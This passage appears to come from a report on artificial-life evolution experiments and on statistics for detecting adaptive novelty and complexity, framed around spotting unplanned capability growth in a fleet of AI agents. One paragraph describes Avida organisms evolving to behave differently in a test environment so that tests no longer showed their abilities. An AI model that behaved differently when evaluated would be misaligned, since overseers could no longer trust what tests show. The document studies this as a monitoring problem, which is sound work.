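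The lineage lost NAND one step before it gained EQU, so an observer who took that loss as a sign of decline would have been wrong. The gain would have looked sudden, since a single mutation completed EQU in 19 of the 23 populations and a double mutation completed it in the other four. But in the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, EQU depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions. Twenty-seven of those 35 had evolved since the ancestor, and all but one were in place before the final mutation. Twenty-two of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions.

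The parents of the first organisms to perform EQU already performed at least four of the eight simpler functions, and typically seven. A record of each organism's functions would therefore have shown the population approaching EQU. Whether such a record gives a reliable warning depends on how many of the 27 populations that never evolved EQU got equally far.

Twenty of the 23 mutations that completed EQU also removed at least one other function, and 20 would have been harmful overall if EQU had not been rewarded. Without the reward, most of these new abilities would probably have soon vanished, much as replicators can appear in a random soup without spreading.

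Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had made success too likely by studying an ability with useful intermediate stages. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such stages, and that their experiment showed what happens without them. This is a good answer for biology, but it doesn't address unplanned abilities, because the experimenters defined EQU beforehand, rewarded it and checked every organism for it. Only the routes to EQU were unplanned, and they ranged from 51 to 721 steps.

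### Harder functions without larger rewards

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, used a version of Avida that removed the extra rewards for harder functions. An organism could obtain the resource it needed to reproduce by performing any of the nine functions. The ancestor performed only NOT, one of the two simplest, and could have kept reproducing without evolving any others.

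Zaman and colleagues introduced parasites into half of the populations. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. After 500,000 updates (Avida's unit of time, in which an organism executes 30 instructions on average), EQU had evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

Complexity rose somewhat even without parasites. Zaman and colleagues measured it as the number of NAND operations behind the hardest function a host performed. NOT had the lowest value at which a host could live, so random change from there could only increase complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared this kind of trend to a drunkard who leaves a pub and ends up at the kerb because the pub wall blocks the other direction. A population that starts near a minimum can therefore become more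 complex on average even if complexity gives no advantage. The populations without parasites provide the baseline for this effect, and complexity rose well above it in the populations with parasites.

An arms race explains only part of the difference. Parasites also kept the functions they had used against earlier hosts. Without this, hosts and parasites might have cycled between two easy functions forever, since a harder function gives no protection against a parasite that also performs it. Most hosts performed one function, but a typical parasite came to perform four or five. A host that returned to an old function would meet parasites that could still infect it, so hosts could escape only by evolving a function that was new to the parasites. Once the easy functions had run out, the new one had to be harder.

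Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by breaking the interaction in several ways.

| Treatment | Complexity of hosts |
|---|---|
| Parasites evolve together with hosts | Highest |
| Parasites removed halfway through | Fell well below that level, but stayed above hosts that never met parasites |
| Parasite population fixed as it stood halfway through an earlier run | Between the levels with and without coevolution |
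| Parasites change as they did in an earlier run, whatever the hosts do | Also in between |
| A single resistant host and a single infective parasite chosen in each round | No detectable difference from hosts without parasites |

The last treatment removed the variety of parasites that kept old functions in circulation, and the gain in complexity disappeared. The treatment with parasites from an earlier run is harder to interpret. Hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of this treatment's runs, so hosts may have fallen short partly because no parasites were left.

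Coevolution with parasites also made it easier for hosts to switch functions. Zaman and colleagues tried every possible single-instruction mutation in the most common host of each population. Mutations that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller, but still present, between pairs of hosts that performed exactly the same functions. Testing what these hosts could do would not have distinguished the two members of a pair, even though the one that had evolved with parasites was more likely to have offspring with a different function.

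Organisms can also adapt to an experimenter's tests. Lehman and colleagues describe an Avida experiment in which a separate test environment determined which mutants stayed in the population. The organisms evolved to reproduce differently there than in the main population, so the test no longer showed what they could do. When a test affects which organisms survive, finding no capability growth is weak evidence that none has occurred.

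### Longer programs that were no more complex

In Ray's long runs, populations moved from 80 to several hundred instructions. Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, checked whether such growth made organisms more complex, using a run of 6 billion executed instructions that again gave organisms processor time in proportion to their length. Organisms grew from 80 instructions long to 526 during the first 1.4 billion executed instructions.

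Standish estimated how many instructions' worth of information an organism needed to behave as it did. A genome in which most instructions can change without affecting behaviour scores low, however long it is. To compare behaviour, he paired organisms from the run and recorded how each pair interacted, which left 26 distinct types. The ancestor had the highest score, at about 70 instructions. An organism of 397 instructions that appeared more than halfway through the run scored only 34.

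The result comes from one run, and Standish noted that complexity might take longer to build up in the unused parts of a genome. It also depends on his definition of behaviour, which could miss something that three organisms do together but no pair does. Ray's cheaters, for example, act between two social organisms. However, Standish found that at least some group behaviour leaves traces in pairs.

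In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish then looked for conditions that would do better, giving each organism processor time in proportion to its length raised to a power. With a power of 0, every organism gets the same amount and short ones win. With a power of 1, length carries no penalty, and organisms grew until one occupied more than half of the memory and had no room to reproduce. Standish tried values from 0.9 to 1, in runs of up to 10 billion instructions. The most complex organism appeared at 0.96, within the first 50 million instructions, and scored almost twice as high as the ancestor. One more organism that scored above the ancestor appeared after 4.1 billion instructions, followed only by simple ones.

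A slight penalty on length therefore seemed to help for a while, but it did not produce lasting growth. Standish called the work a small pilot study and did no statistical tests. He also replaced the usual random number generator, which runs a short algorithm, with one that draws on physical unpredictability in the computer. He reasoned that an algorithm cannot create information, so a closed simulation can never become more complex than its starting state and program allow. The new generator gave slightly higher scores, but the difference was probably not statistically significant.

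Length can increase for a reason unrelated to new functions. Lehman and colleagues describe bloat in genetic programming, which evolves programs to perform a set task. Extra code that does nothing makes a random change less likely to hit code that matters, so padded programs have more offspring that work as well as their parents. The padding therefore spreads, and it slows further improvement. In other experiments, organisms could evolve their own mutation rates, and they evolved to stop mutating altogether. Avoiding harmful mutations helped in the short run but left the population unable to adapt.

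In the office fleet, the size of the shared folder is the equivalent of genome length. A folder that triples in size may contain three times as many useful scripts, or just old versions that agents keep in case a new one breaks.

### Activity without rising complexity in Genesis

A population may also keep producing lasting changes without becoming more complex. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) built a platform to find out what keeps evolution going without a fitness function. Its agents must stay within fixed resource limits, and the amount of energy they must spend rises faster than the length of their genomes. One mechanism tightens or loosens the constraints to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable. Another removes members of dominant lineages and brings back archived genotypes when novelty runs low.

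Sharma ran 12 populations of 512 agents for 10,000 generations each, gradually removing the fitness function. Sharma used a persistence filter, counting a run as sustained if, typically, at least 10% of genome changes lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of the 12 runs qualified, more than with any of the four comparison methods, which included random search. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 82%. When Sharma removed either of the two regulating mechanisms, more than 90% of runs failed.

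Sharma used compression to estimate the complexity of what the agents did. In all seven successful runs, this complexity levelled off at between 140 and 155, although the agents kept changing and many of the changes lasted.

The claim that Genesis has no fitness function needs some qualification. Genesis has no single score, but its designer chose energy efficiency, resource gathering and stability of interactions as the qualities that determine survival. An agent survives if no other agent beats it on the three taken together. The platform also reintroduces old genotypes from its archive whenever novelty drops, so some of the activity comes from that intervention.

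A second experiment tested whether agents that can alter their surroundings would exceed the ceiling. Sharma gave agents an action that released a lasting chemical into nearby cells. In ten runs the action worked as described. In ten sham-control runs, agents could take the same action and incurred the same penalty, but no chemical appeared. Any difference between the two groups would come from the altered environment, not from the penalty.

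After 50,000 generations, the chemical had built up to an average level of 0.48 in the real runs and was absent from the sham runs. The agents' action sequences had a complexity of 0.068 in both. Without the sham control, the build-up might have looked like progress, although the agents did not respond to the chemical.

This negative result is useful but weaker than it first appears, because the measure that had levelled off at 140 to 155 in the earlier runs was zero in every run of both groups. The agents in the second experiment were nowhere near the ceiling they were supposed to break. The experiment therefore could not show whether altering the environment would help agents that had reached it. Sharma's explanation is that new forms need protection from competitors while they develop. In a first trial with such protection, the real and sham runs diverged in genome size and number of species,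 but the trial had only two random starting points and lasted 500 generations.

The same control would work for agents that write notes to one another. An operator could let one group write to a shared folder and let another spend as much effort writing to a folder that nobody reads. If both groups improve equally, the shared notes are not the cause.

### Separate niches and limited contact

Cicala and colleagues found that their populations solved harder problems when groups with different tasks occasionally mixed. They divided their Z80 soup among 32 grids and gave each grid a different polynomial to compute. Correct answers made a program up to about three times as likely to interact with another program, which gave it more chances to copy itself. Most pairings were between neighbours, but 5% were with a program drawn from the whole population.

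Populations with no contact between grids solved nothing harder than first-order polynomials such as 2x + 1. Populations that drew 50% of pairings from the whole population also did badly on the harder tasks. When 5% of pairings came from the whole population, solutions to easier tasks spread to other grids and became starting points for solving harder tasks.

Giving the whole population a single task did not help, even though each task then had 32 times as many programs working on it. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for numerically close answers did not help either, probably because a program that outputs 47 when the answer is 48 may contain nothing useful for computing the polynomial. In Avida, by contrast, the rewarded steps towards EQU were complete functions that an organism could build into something else.

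Cicala and colleagues tried moving a whole population through the tasks in two separate orders, one from easy to hard and one based on the ancestry of successful programs in earlier runs. The ancestry-based order did much better on quadratic and cubic polynomials. Someone trying to anticipate the next ability by ranking tasks by difficulty would have chosen the worse order.

Progress also depended on how many bytes copying left free for solving tasks. The first replicators to take over used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. It recovered after other replicators, which needed only a few bytes for copying, replaced them. The 32-byte length still limited what could evolve. When the system did the copying, programs could use their whole length for computing, and populations solved more of the hard tasks.

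The range of contact can also affect whether complexity lasts. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave Z80 programs a limited supply of energy and an instruction, STEAL, that takes energy from a partner but destroys a fifth of it. Stealing gives a program more energy in any single encounter, but it became rare because pairs that stole too much ran short of energy to copy themselves. When all programs received the same amount of energy, stealing became rare whether programs met at random or met only their four nearest neighbours, though the replicators were more complex when contact was limited to neighbours. When energy was unevenly distributed, populations with random contact collapsed into simpler programs with less energy, while those with only neighbour contact kept their complexity.

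Jha and colleagues measured complexity with high-order entropy, which also rises when there are copies of a single program. Populations of neighbours were also more uniform, so some of the difference in entropy may reflect uniformity rather than more complicated programs.

Across these experiments, complexity grew when simpler abilities were useful in themselves, when other organisms kept changing what was useful, or when groups with different tasks occasionally exchanged material. It stalled when only a distant goal was rewarded, when parasites disappeared or stopped responding to their hosts, or when the environment offered little that a more complex organism could exploit. Standish attributes the stalling of Tierra and Avida to this lack of opportunities in the environment. In the experiments with EQU and polynomials, larger populations and more attempts did not make up for the missing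 conditions.

An office fleet meets several of the conditions for growth. A script that reads invoices is useful even before anyone has written one to match payments. Accounts and purchasing agents have different tasks but share a folder, and the suppliers and fraudsters who write to them change their methods in response. The conditions for stalling are less reassuring, because they were found in systems that change mostly by random mutation and copying. EQU never evolved when it was the only function rewarded, because nothing preserved its parts until they worked together. But an agent with a language model can plan a program with twenty parts and write it in one session, even if none of the parts is useful alone.

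## Measuring whether novelties are adaptive

Researchers who studied Tierra and Avida found new abilities by dissecting organisms or by testing for functions they had listed beforehand. Both methods depend on knowing roughly what to look for. In the early 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a more general method called evolutionary activity statistics. It requires only a record of which components existed when, and it treats long survival as a sign that a component is useful. The main difficulty is estimating how long a useless component would have survived by chance.

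### Counting how long components last

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to every component. The counter goes up by one at each time step at which the component exists, and it has no effect on the run. In the form that later work uses, the activity of component i at time t is

Δ_i(t) = 1 if component i exists at time t, otherwise 0

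a_i(t) = the sum of Δ_i over all steps up to t if component i exists at time t, otherwise 0

A genotype that dies out therefore has an activity of zero, but if it reappears, it resumes its old count. Four statistics describe the whole population:

- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components with a_i(t) > 0.
- Total activity, A_cum(t), is the sum of a_i(t) over all components.
- Mean activity is A_cum(t) / D(t).
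- New activity, A_new(t), is the sum of a_i(t) over components with a_0 ≤ a_i(t) ≤ a_1, divided by D(t).

The lower bound, a_0, excludes components that may have survived by luck, and the upper bound, a_1, excludes those that became established long ago. "New" components are therefore those that have only recently lasted long enough to look adaptive, even if they first appeared much earlier.

### Building the shadow run

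Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that gather resources, fight, trade and mate. They paired each Echo run with a shadow run, whose members had nothing but a genotype and a record of births and deaths. The shadow run worked as follows:

1. For every birth in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduced.
2. The offspring inherited its parent's genotype unless a mutation gave it a new one. Mutations had the same probability as in the real run.
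3. For every death in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population died.

The two populations therefore had the same turnover, but no genotype in the shadow could last because it was well adapted. Bedau and colleagues normalised each statistic by subtracting its value in the shadow run from its value in the real run. This matters most when mutation is switched off. A single genotype then fills the population and its activity rises by one at every step, which looks like endless adaptive success. The same happens in the shadow, so the normalised activity is zero.

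The shadow also sets the lower bound. Bedau and colleagues counted how often each activity value occurred in each run, across all components and time steps. Low values were more common in the shadow and high values in the real run, because selection removes poor genotypes early and preserves good ones. The two counts are equal at some value, a′. Bedau and colleagues set a_0 below a′ and a_1 above it, each by 5% of the difference between a′ and the highest activity in either run. In one Echo run of 5 million steps, a′ was 210,000 and the band ran from 170,000 to 250,000. This cut-off is lenient because an activity of a′ is as common in the shadow as in the real run.

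### A worked example

Suppose a run lasts ten steps and contains five components.

| Component | Steps at which it exists | Activity at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| W | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| X | 3 to 10 | 8 |
| Y | 5 to 6 | 0 |
| Z | 7 to 10 | 4 |

Suppose also that the shadow run contains seven components, which exist at steps 1–4, 1–6, 3–7, 6–10, 7–10, 8–10 and 9–10. An activity of 5 occurs three times in the shadow run (at steps 5, 7 and 10) and twice in the real run. An activity of 6 occurs once in the shadow run and twice in the real run. The shadow run also has the higher count at every value below 5, and the real run has the higher count at every value above 6, so a′ lies between 5 and 6. The 5% rule would give a band too narrow to contain a whole number, so this example uses a_0 = 6 and a_1 = 7.

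| Step | Real D | Real total | Real mean | Real new | Shadow D | Shadow total | Shadow mean | Shadow new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 2.3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 12 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 11 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
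| 7 | 3 | 13 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 3 | 8 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 16 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 19 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 22 | 7.3 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 | 0 |

At step 8, for example, V has an activity of 8, X of 6 and Z of 2. The total is 16 and the mean is 16/3. Only X falls within the band, so new activity is 6/3, or 2. V counted as new at steps 6 and 7, although it had been present from the start.

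By step 10, normalised total activity is 22 − 14 = 8 and normalised mean activity is about 3.8. New activity averages 0.87 per step in the real run and 0.2 in the shadow. These differences suggest selection, but with so few components they could easily be due to chance. For the first four steps, the real run does no better than its shadow.

### Classes of long-term behaviour

Bedau and colleagues used long-term trends in these statistics to sort evolving systems into three classes. Channon later divided the unbounded class into three variants in *Passing the ALife test* (2001). Bedau and colleagues had observed only variant 3a.

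| Class | Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2 | Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3a | Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3b | Unbounded | Bounded | Positive | Unbounded |
| 3c | Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Unbounded |

In all variants of class 3, total activity grows without limit while new adaptations keep appearing. Papers number the classes differently, and *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* calls this unbounded class "class 4".

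Bedau and colleagues define "unbounded" more strictly than in everyday use. A statistic is unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above some positive level in the long run, so it must grow at least in proportion to time. A statistic that grew as √t would rise forever but still count as bounded, because √t/t falls toward zero, from 0.01 at step 10,000 to 0.001 at step 1,000,000. A statistic is positive if its average over time stays above some positive level in the long run.

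### The fossil record and the first artificial systems

In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997), Bedau, Snyder and colleagues compared two artificial systems with the fossil record since the Cambrian explosion. They used taxonomic families as the fossil record's components, with one data set covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other covering 3,358 families of marine animals. In the fossil record, diversity and total activity rose faster than linearly, while mean activity rose until the Permian period and then showed no trend. A year later, Bedau, Snyder and Packard added new activity to the analysis and found that it was positive, which put the biosphere in class 3a.

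The artificial systems showed no such long-term growth. Evita resembled Tierra, but its programs could not run one another's code, so they could improve only by copying themselves faster. Most of the improvement came at the very beginning. In Bugs, agents looked for food on small blocks of nine cells, and a strategy that used more of the cells could support more agents. At least three major innovations appeared during the first fifth of the run. After these early gains, both populations mostly drifted among genotypes that worked equally well.

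Echo allowed richer interactions but never got beyond class 2. It was in class 1 when there was almost no mutation, and when there was so much that nearly every agent had a unique genotype. It reached class 2 at intermediate mutation rates, provided that agents interacted often and the metabolic tax was fairly high.

The fossil record has no shadow run, which weakens the comparison with the biosphere. Bedau and colleagues argue that it needs none, since a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a fossil. The families in the record were therefore probably viable, but this doesn't show how long they would have lasted if chance had decided which survived. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge this bias but leave measuring it to later work.

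### Geb, the first artificial system to pass

Alastair Channon's Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares that holds at most 400 agents. An agent's genome contains rules for growing a neural network. The network takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents and can make the agent reproduce, kill whatever is in front of it, turn or move forward. Geb has no fitness function. Agents die only when others kill them or put offspring in their place.

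In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to fight and reproduce. Its members kept one another moving because each agent's output stimulated its neighbours. Rivals then evolved that turned to face these agents and held their direction while attacking. Most of the rivals' networks were already very hard to understand, and Channon could say little about later species except that they behaved differently.

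Many changes to a Geb genome have no effect on the agent, so counting whole genotypes as components would have recorded a constant turnover of equivalent versions. Counting whole growth rules would have caused the same problem to a lesser degree. Channon therefore counted only part of each rule, the label that determines which neurons it applies to and the instructions for connecting them, and included only rules that an agent would use as it grew. The limits on agents and neurons kept diversity bounded, so 3b was the only variant of class 3 that Geb could reach.

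In a run of 6 million steps, the crossing point came at an activity of 142,000, but by the end many components in the shadow had also reached that level. Channon made the test stricter by setting the band from 280,000 to 320,000. In the last million steps, less than 3.5% of the shadow's activity values were above the lower bound, while about 27% of the real run's were above the upper one. New activity was still positive, and total and mean activity kept growing well beyond the shadow's. Seventeen of 20 runs gave this result. In two of the other three, the population nearly died out, and in the third the only species evolved to turn and kill without ever reproducing.

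### Channon's repair of the baseline

After passing the test, Channon looked for faults in it and found two. One is that after millions of steps under random selection, the shadow population has little in common with the real population it is supposed to match. The real population probably contains clusters of similar, successful components, so a mutation there is more likely to produce another successful one. A difference in activity may therefore come from what each population already contains rather than from current selection.

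The other fault is that a single surviving component can keep the mean rising. If diversity stays at 50 and one component survives forever, that component alone raises mean activity by 1/50 at every step, even if the other 49 are constantly replaced. Channon proposed using the median instead. With the original shadow, however, Geb's normalised median activity appeared to be bounded, so Geb would have failed this stricter test.

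Channon (2006), in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, describes a repair. Every 1,000 steps, Geb records which components exist. Immediately afterwards, the shadow becomes an exact copy of the real population, and it then runs under random selection until the next record. The comparison takes place separately for each component:

normalised increment = Δ_i(t) in the real run − Δ_i(t) in the shadow

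The increment is 1 if the component survives only in the real run, −1 if it survives only in the shadow, and 0 if it survives in both. Normalised activity is the sum of these increments. If X exists in the real run at eight successive records but is missing from the shadow at three of them, its raw activity is 8 and its normalised activity is 3.

This method needs a different lower bound. A component with no effect on survival is equally likely to disappear from either run, so its normalised activity drifts symmetrically around zero. The lowest value any component reaches therefore indicates how far above zero chance alone can raise a component's activity. In Geb no component fell as low as −30, so Channon set the threshold at 30 and counted each component that reached it as new once, at the record where it first did so.

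The interval between resets must be long enough for the shadow to lose components but short enough to keep it from drifting. Genomes in Geb often contain several copies of a useful rule, which can protect it even during sustained random selection. Channon considered 1,000 steps long enough because the shadow frequently lost even the components with the highest activity.

With the repaired baseline, normalised median activity grew throughout a run of 8 million steps and new activity stayed positive, so Geb was again in class 3b. Fifteen of 20 runs had this result. Of the other five populations, three effectively died out and two stagnated when their only species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small populations, which could rarely support more than two species.

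The reasons for the repair apply to any system, and the repair makes the baseline fairer. But it also reversed the apparent result for the median, and Channon designed both the repair and the system that passed. Tests by other people on other systems are therefore particularly valuable.

### Attempts to pass with unlifelike systems

Stout and Spector (2005), in *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics*, tried without success to "break" the scheme by getting a class 3 result from systems that nobody would regard as lifelike. *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) lists the systems they tested: populations that changed only by drift, populations with a fixed fitness function, and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals, in both simple and more elaborate forms.

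Stout and Spector noticed that simple fitness functions forced a trade-off. A population can keep its good solutions under a fixed function, but it eventually has nothing left to discover. If the function changes, the population must keep adapting, but its earlier adaptations lose their value and disappear before much activity builds up. To pass the test, a system has to make new adaptations necessary while keeping old ones useful. They thought no simple fitness function was likely to do this. They also considered Channon's repair particularly important because it prevents the real and shadow populations from diverging at random. Their experiments make a false pass seem less likely but can't rule one out, and Stout and Spector say the scheme may have other shortcomings.

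Maley (1999) had already raised doubts about the test in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, which used deliberately simple models to see what it would take to pass. In one model, parasites spread over a 256 by 256 grid in which each cell held a fixed host. Each parasite was a 32-bit string whose fitness was the number of bits that matched its host's. Diversity and mean activity grew steadily until the grid was half full, when Maley stopped the run. Maley classed the model as unbounded and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measures.

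Channon rejects this claim because the model's new activity was lower than its shadow's. Maley had acknowledged the gap and expected the two curves to cross if the model kept growing. Channon is right on the published results, because the model had not yet met the requirement for new activity. But the other statistics can look like unbounded growth when a population is still spreading into empty cells.

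### ToLSim in 2026

Channon's 2024 procedure begins by measuring raw total activity, which requires no shadow run. If this total is bounded, the test can stop there, because subtracting the shadow run's activity can only lower it. Besides the biosphere, only Geb and a computational ecosystem by Peter-Paul Pichler had passed this first step, and only Geb had also passed with normalised statistics.

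In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the procedure to ToLSim, the Tree of Life Simulation. ToLSim's agents move around a 50-by-50 grid, eat one another, clone themselves and die. They inherit numerical traits such as speed, lifespan and the energy they spend on each offspring. De Pinho and Sinapayen treated each value of a trait as a component, so a speed of 3 was one component and a speed of 4 another.

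In 20 runs of 2 million steps, raw total activity looked unbounded in eight, bounded in four and unclear in eight. Subtracting the shadow to account for chance left total and median activity bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity almost always zero. An observer who relied on the raw figures could therefore have wrongly concluded that growth was unbounded in eight runs.

De Pinho and Sinapayen conclude that ToLSim may not be open-ended, but also that genes may have been the wrong level to study. There is reason to suspect the choice of component, because speeds of 30 and 31 count as unrelated although they may have nearly the same effect. The components also leave out the inherited sensors that determine which prey an agent can detect, so an improvement in hunting could go unrecorded.

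The threshold may also have excluded modest adaptations. It is the most negative value of normalised activity with its sign reversed, and in the ToLSim run that de Pinho and Sinapayen present as typical, the median component fell to about −80. The threshold in that run must therefore have been at least 80. This would not explain why total and median activity declined. De Pinho and Sinapayen also judged all the trends by eye, and they recommend a more systematic method.

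### What the statistics can miss

The choice of component can change the result even when the events are the same. If W and X in the worked example are two versions of one function, an observer who groups them sees a single component that exists at all ten steps. Total activity at step 10 is then 24 instead of 22, and mean activity is 8 instead of 7.3. An observer who tracks only the ability to self-replicate sees one component that never disappears and no new activity.

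Bedau and colleagues accept that a system can belong to different classes at different levels, such as genes and whole organisms. They also anticipated Ackley's objection that components chosen in advance can miss new, larger units. They expect large innovations to leave traces at other levels. For example, the origin of multicellular life would have shown up in a count of cell types. That may hold for major transitions, but there is less reason to expect it of smaller ones. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out that researchers have chosen components case by case, so comparisons between systems need care.

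No finite run can show that growth is unbounded, because the definition depends on what happens as time goes to infinity. The early part of the Bugs run resembled the fossil record, but then its growth stopped. Bedau and colleagues raised the possibility that the biosphere is also still in a temporary growth phase. Channon now recommends reporting that a statistic grew without apparent limit up to a stated time. For detecting unplanned capability growth, new activity matters more than unboundedness because it can reveal a single adaptation, even in a population that later stagnates.

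Unbounded activity is also a poor guide to how complex a population will become. In later experiments with Geb, the number of genome segments used in building an agent grew only with the logarithm of population size or of the maximum number of neurons, whichever was lower. Channon calculates that if this trend continued, a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would produce at most about 53 active "genes" per agent, whereas mice and humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

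A component may persist without being useful. A harmless gene can last because it sits next to a valuable one, and comparison with a shadow run would not expose it, since random selection in the shadow removes the advantage of both. Channon counts a component as existing only while it is in use, so genes that merely remain in the genome get no credit. In the office fleet, this would mean counting the days agents run a script, not the days it stays in the folder. Dolson and colleagues offer a persistence filter as a simpler alternative to a shadow run, but Channon objects that the filter keeps components that have lasted by luck.

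An arms race can also produce many real abilities but little measured activity, because useful components may disappear quickly. In another of Maley's models, hosts and parasites evolved together. When a mutation that helped one side spread widely, it created strong selection on the other side to counter it, and the mutation then became a disadvantage. Adaptation was constant, but components were so short-lived that their activity differed less from the shadow's than in the model with fixed hosts.

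As with a persistence filter, even a lasting ability counts as new only after a delay. Geb's original lower bound of 280,000 steps was almost 5% of the run. With the repaired baseline, a component gains at most one point per record, so it needs at least 30,000 steps to reach the threshold of 30.

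## Measuring complexity and novelty

Complexity and novelty each need their own measure, because a component with high evolutionary activity has lasted a long time but may be neither complex nor new. Dolson and colleagues point out that activity statistics don't distinguish selection that preserves a component from selection that favours change. A payment script that agents run unaltered for a year gains activity every day, even though the fleet becomes no more capable. Length is also a poor guide, because genome length varies greatly between species with little relation to their complexity, and Tierra's organisms grew several times longer without becoming more complex. High-order entropy isn't enough either, because it also rises when copies of one simple program fill a population.

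### How much information a genome holds

Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, define physical complexity as the amount of information a genome stores about the environment it evolved in. They estimate it from how much each site varies across an adapted population. Where every mutation is harmful, selection removes the mutants and all surviving genomes have the same instruction. Where mutations have no effect, they accumulate until the site is random. For a genome of ℓ sites and an alphabet of D instructions,

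C = ℓ − Σ H(i), where H(i) = −Σ p_d(i) log_D p_d(i)

p_d(i) is the share of the population with instruction d at site i. H(i) is 0 if the site never varies and 1 if all instructions are equally common there, so C is measured in instructions.

Suppose a population consists of four genomes, each with five sites, and the alphabet is A, B, C and D.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
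| Genome 1 | A | C | D | A | B |
| Genome 2 | A | C | D | B | B |
| Genome 3 | A | C | B | C | A |
| Genome 4 | A | C | B | D | C |
| H(i) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The variabilities add up to 2.25, so C = 5 − 2.25 = 2.75 instructions. A real estimate would need many more genomes. *Self-Organisation of Evolving Agent Populations in Digital Ecosystems* (2012) applies the measure to evolving software agents and notes the advantage of not needing a description of the environment.

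Adami and colleagues compared two 100-instruction Avida genomes from before and after a major adaptation, 203 generations apart. They estimated each genome's complexity by testing its mutants directly instead of sampling the population. Complexity rose from about 49 to 55 instructions when they counted all mutants at least as fit as the original genome. The gain was 3 instructions when they counted only the equally fit mutants.

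Complexity estimates from a population are too high just after a successful genotype has spread, because all the members are then close relatives and even useless sites hardly vary. The estimate falls again as mutations accumulate. A population that starts from identical copies gets the highest possible score before it has evolved at all. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, therefore prefer to call the quantity "genomic consistency".

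Interactions between sites cause another error. Suppose two sites must contain the same letter, but any of the four letters will do. Four of the 16 combinations work, so the pair holds one letter's worth of information. In a varied population both sites look random, and the formula gives 0. If an experimenter instead takes a genome with A at both sites and mutates one site at a time, every mutation breaks the match, so both sites look fixed and the formula gives 2.

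Adami and colleagues argue that physical complexity must increase in a large asexual population if the environment is fixed and fitness depends only on an organism's own genome. A changing environment can reduce complexity by making some genes useless. Tierra does not meet these conditions, because its organisms are part of one another's environment.

### Counting genotypes that behave alike

For interacting organisms, Standish uses a definition that takes account of interactions between sites:

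C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω

Here ω is the number of programs of length ℓ that behave the same way as the organism, and 32 is the number of instructions in Tierra. For the two matching sites, with an alphabet of four, ω is 4, so the formula gives the correct result, 2 − log₄ 4 = 1.

An exact count is possible only for very short programs because, as *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world* (2021) notes, the calculation requires knowing what every possible genotype does. The exhaustive search of eight-instruction programs in Avida found 914 replicators, which gives a complexity of 8 − log₂₆ 914, or about 5.9 instructions. If a Tierra organism has a complexity of 60 instructions, only one random program in 32⁶⁰ behaves like it, so random sampling would never find another.

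Standish's *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* tests whether two organisms behave alike by pairing each with the same partners. For each pairing, Standish records whether the organism reproduces once, repeatedly or never, what offspring it has, how long it takes, and how often it matches patterns in the partner's code. Two organisms are equivalent if their records agree for every partner. One 24-hour run produced 1,660 organisms. Standish kept every second one, and these had only 103 distinct phenotypes.

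To estimate ω, Standish starts from one organism and follows chains of single mutations that leave its behaviour unchanged, sampling at random where the chains branch heavily. The method misses equivalent programs that no such chain reaches, so it overestimates complexity. Although Standish usually stopped after two mutations, the 26 types in his later run took nearly eight years of processor time. Counting the sites where mutations changed behaviour took about three hours, and the chain method's estimates were at most 58% higher than those from the count. The count is therefore a reasonable substitute when an operator needs an answer during a run.

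### The MODES toolbox

Dolson and colleagues designed MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) to make results from different systems comparable. It removes short-lived variants and idle code, then calculates four measures from what is left.

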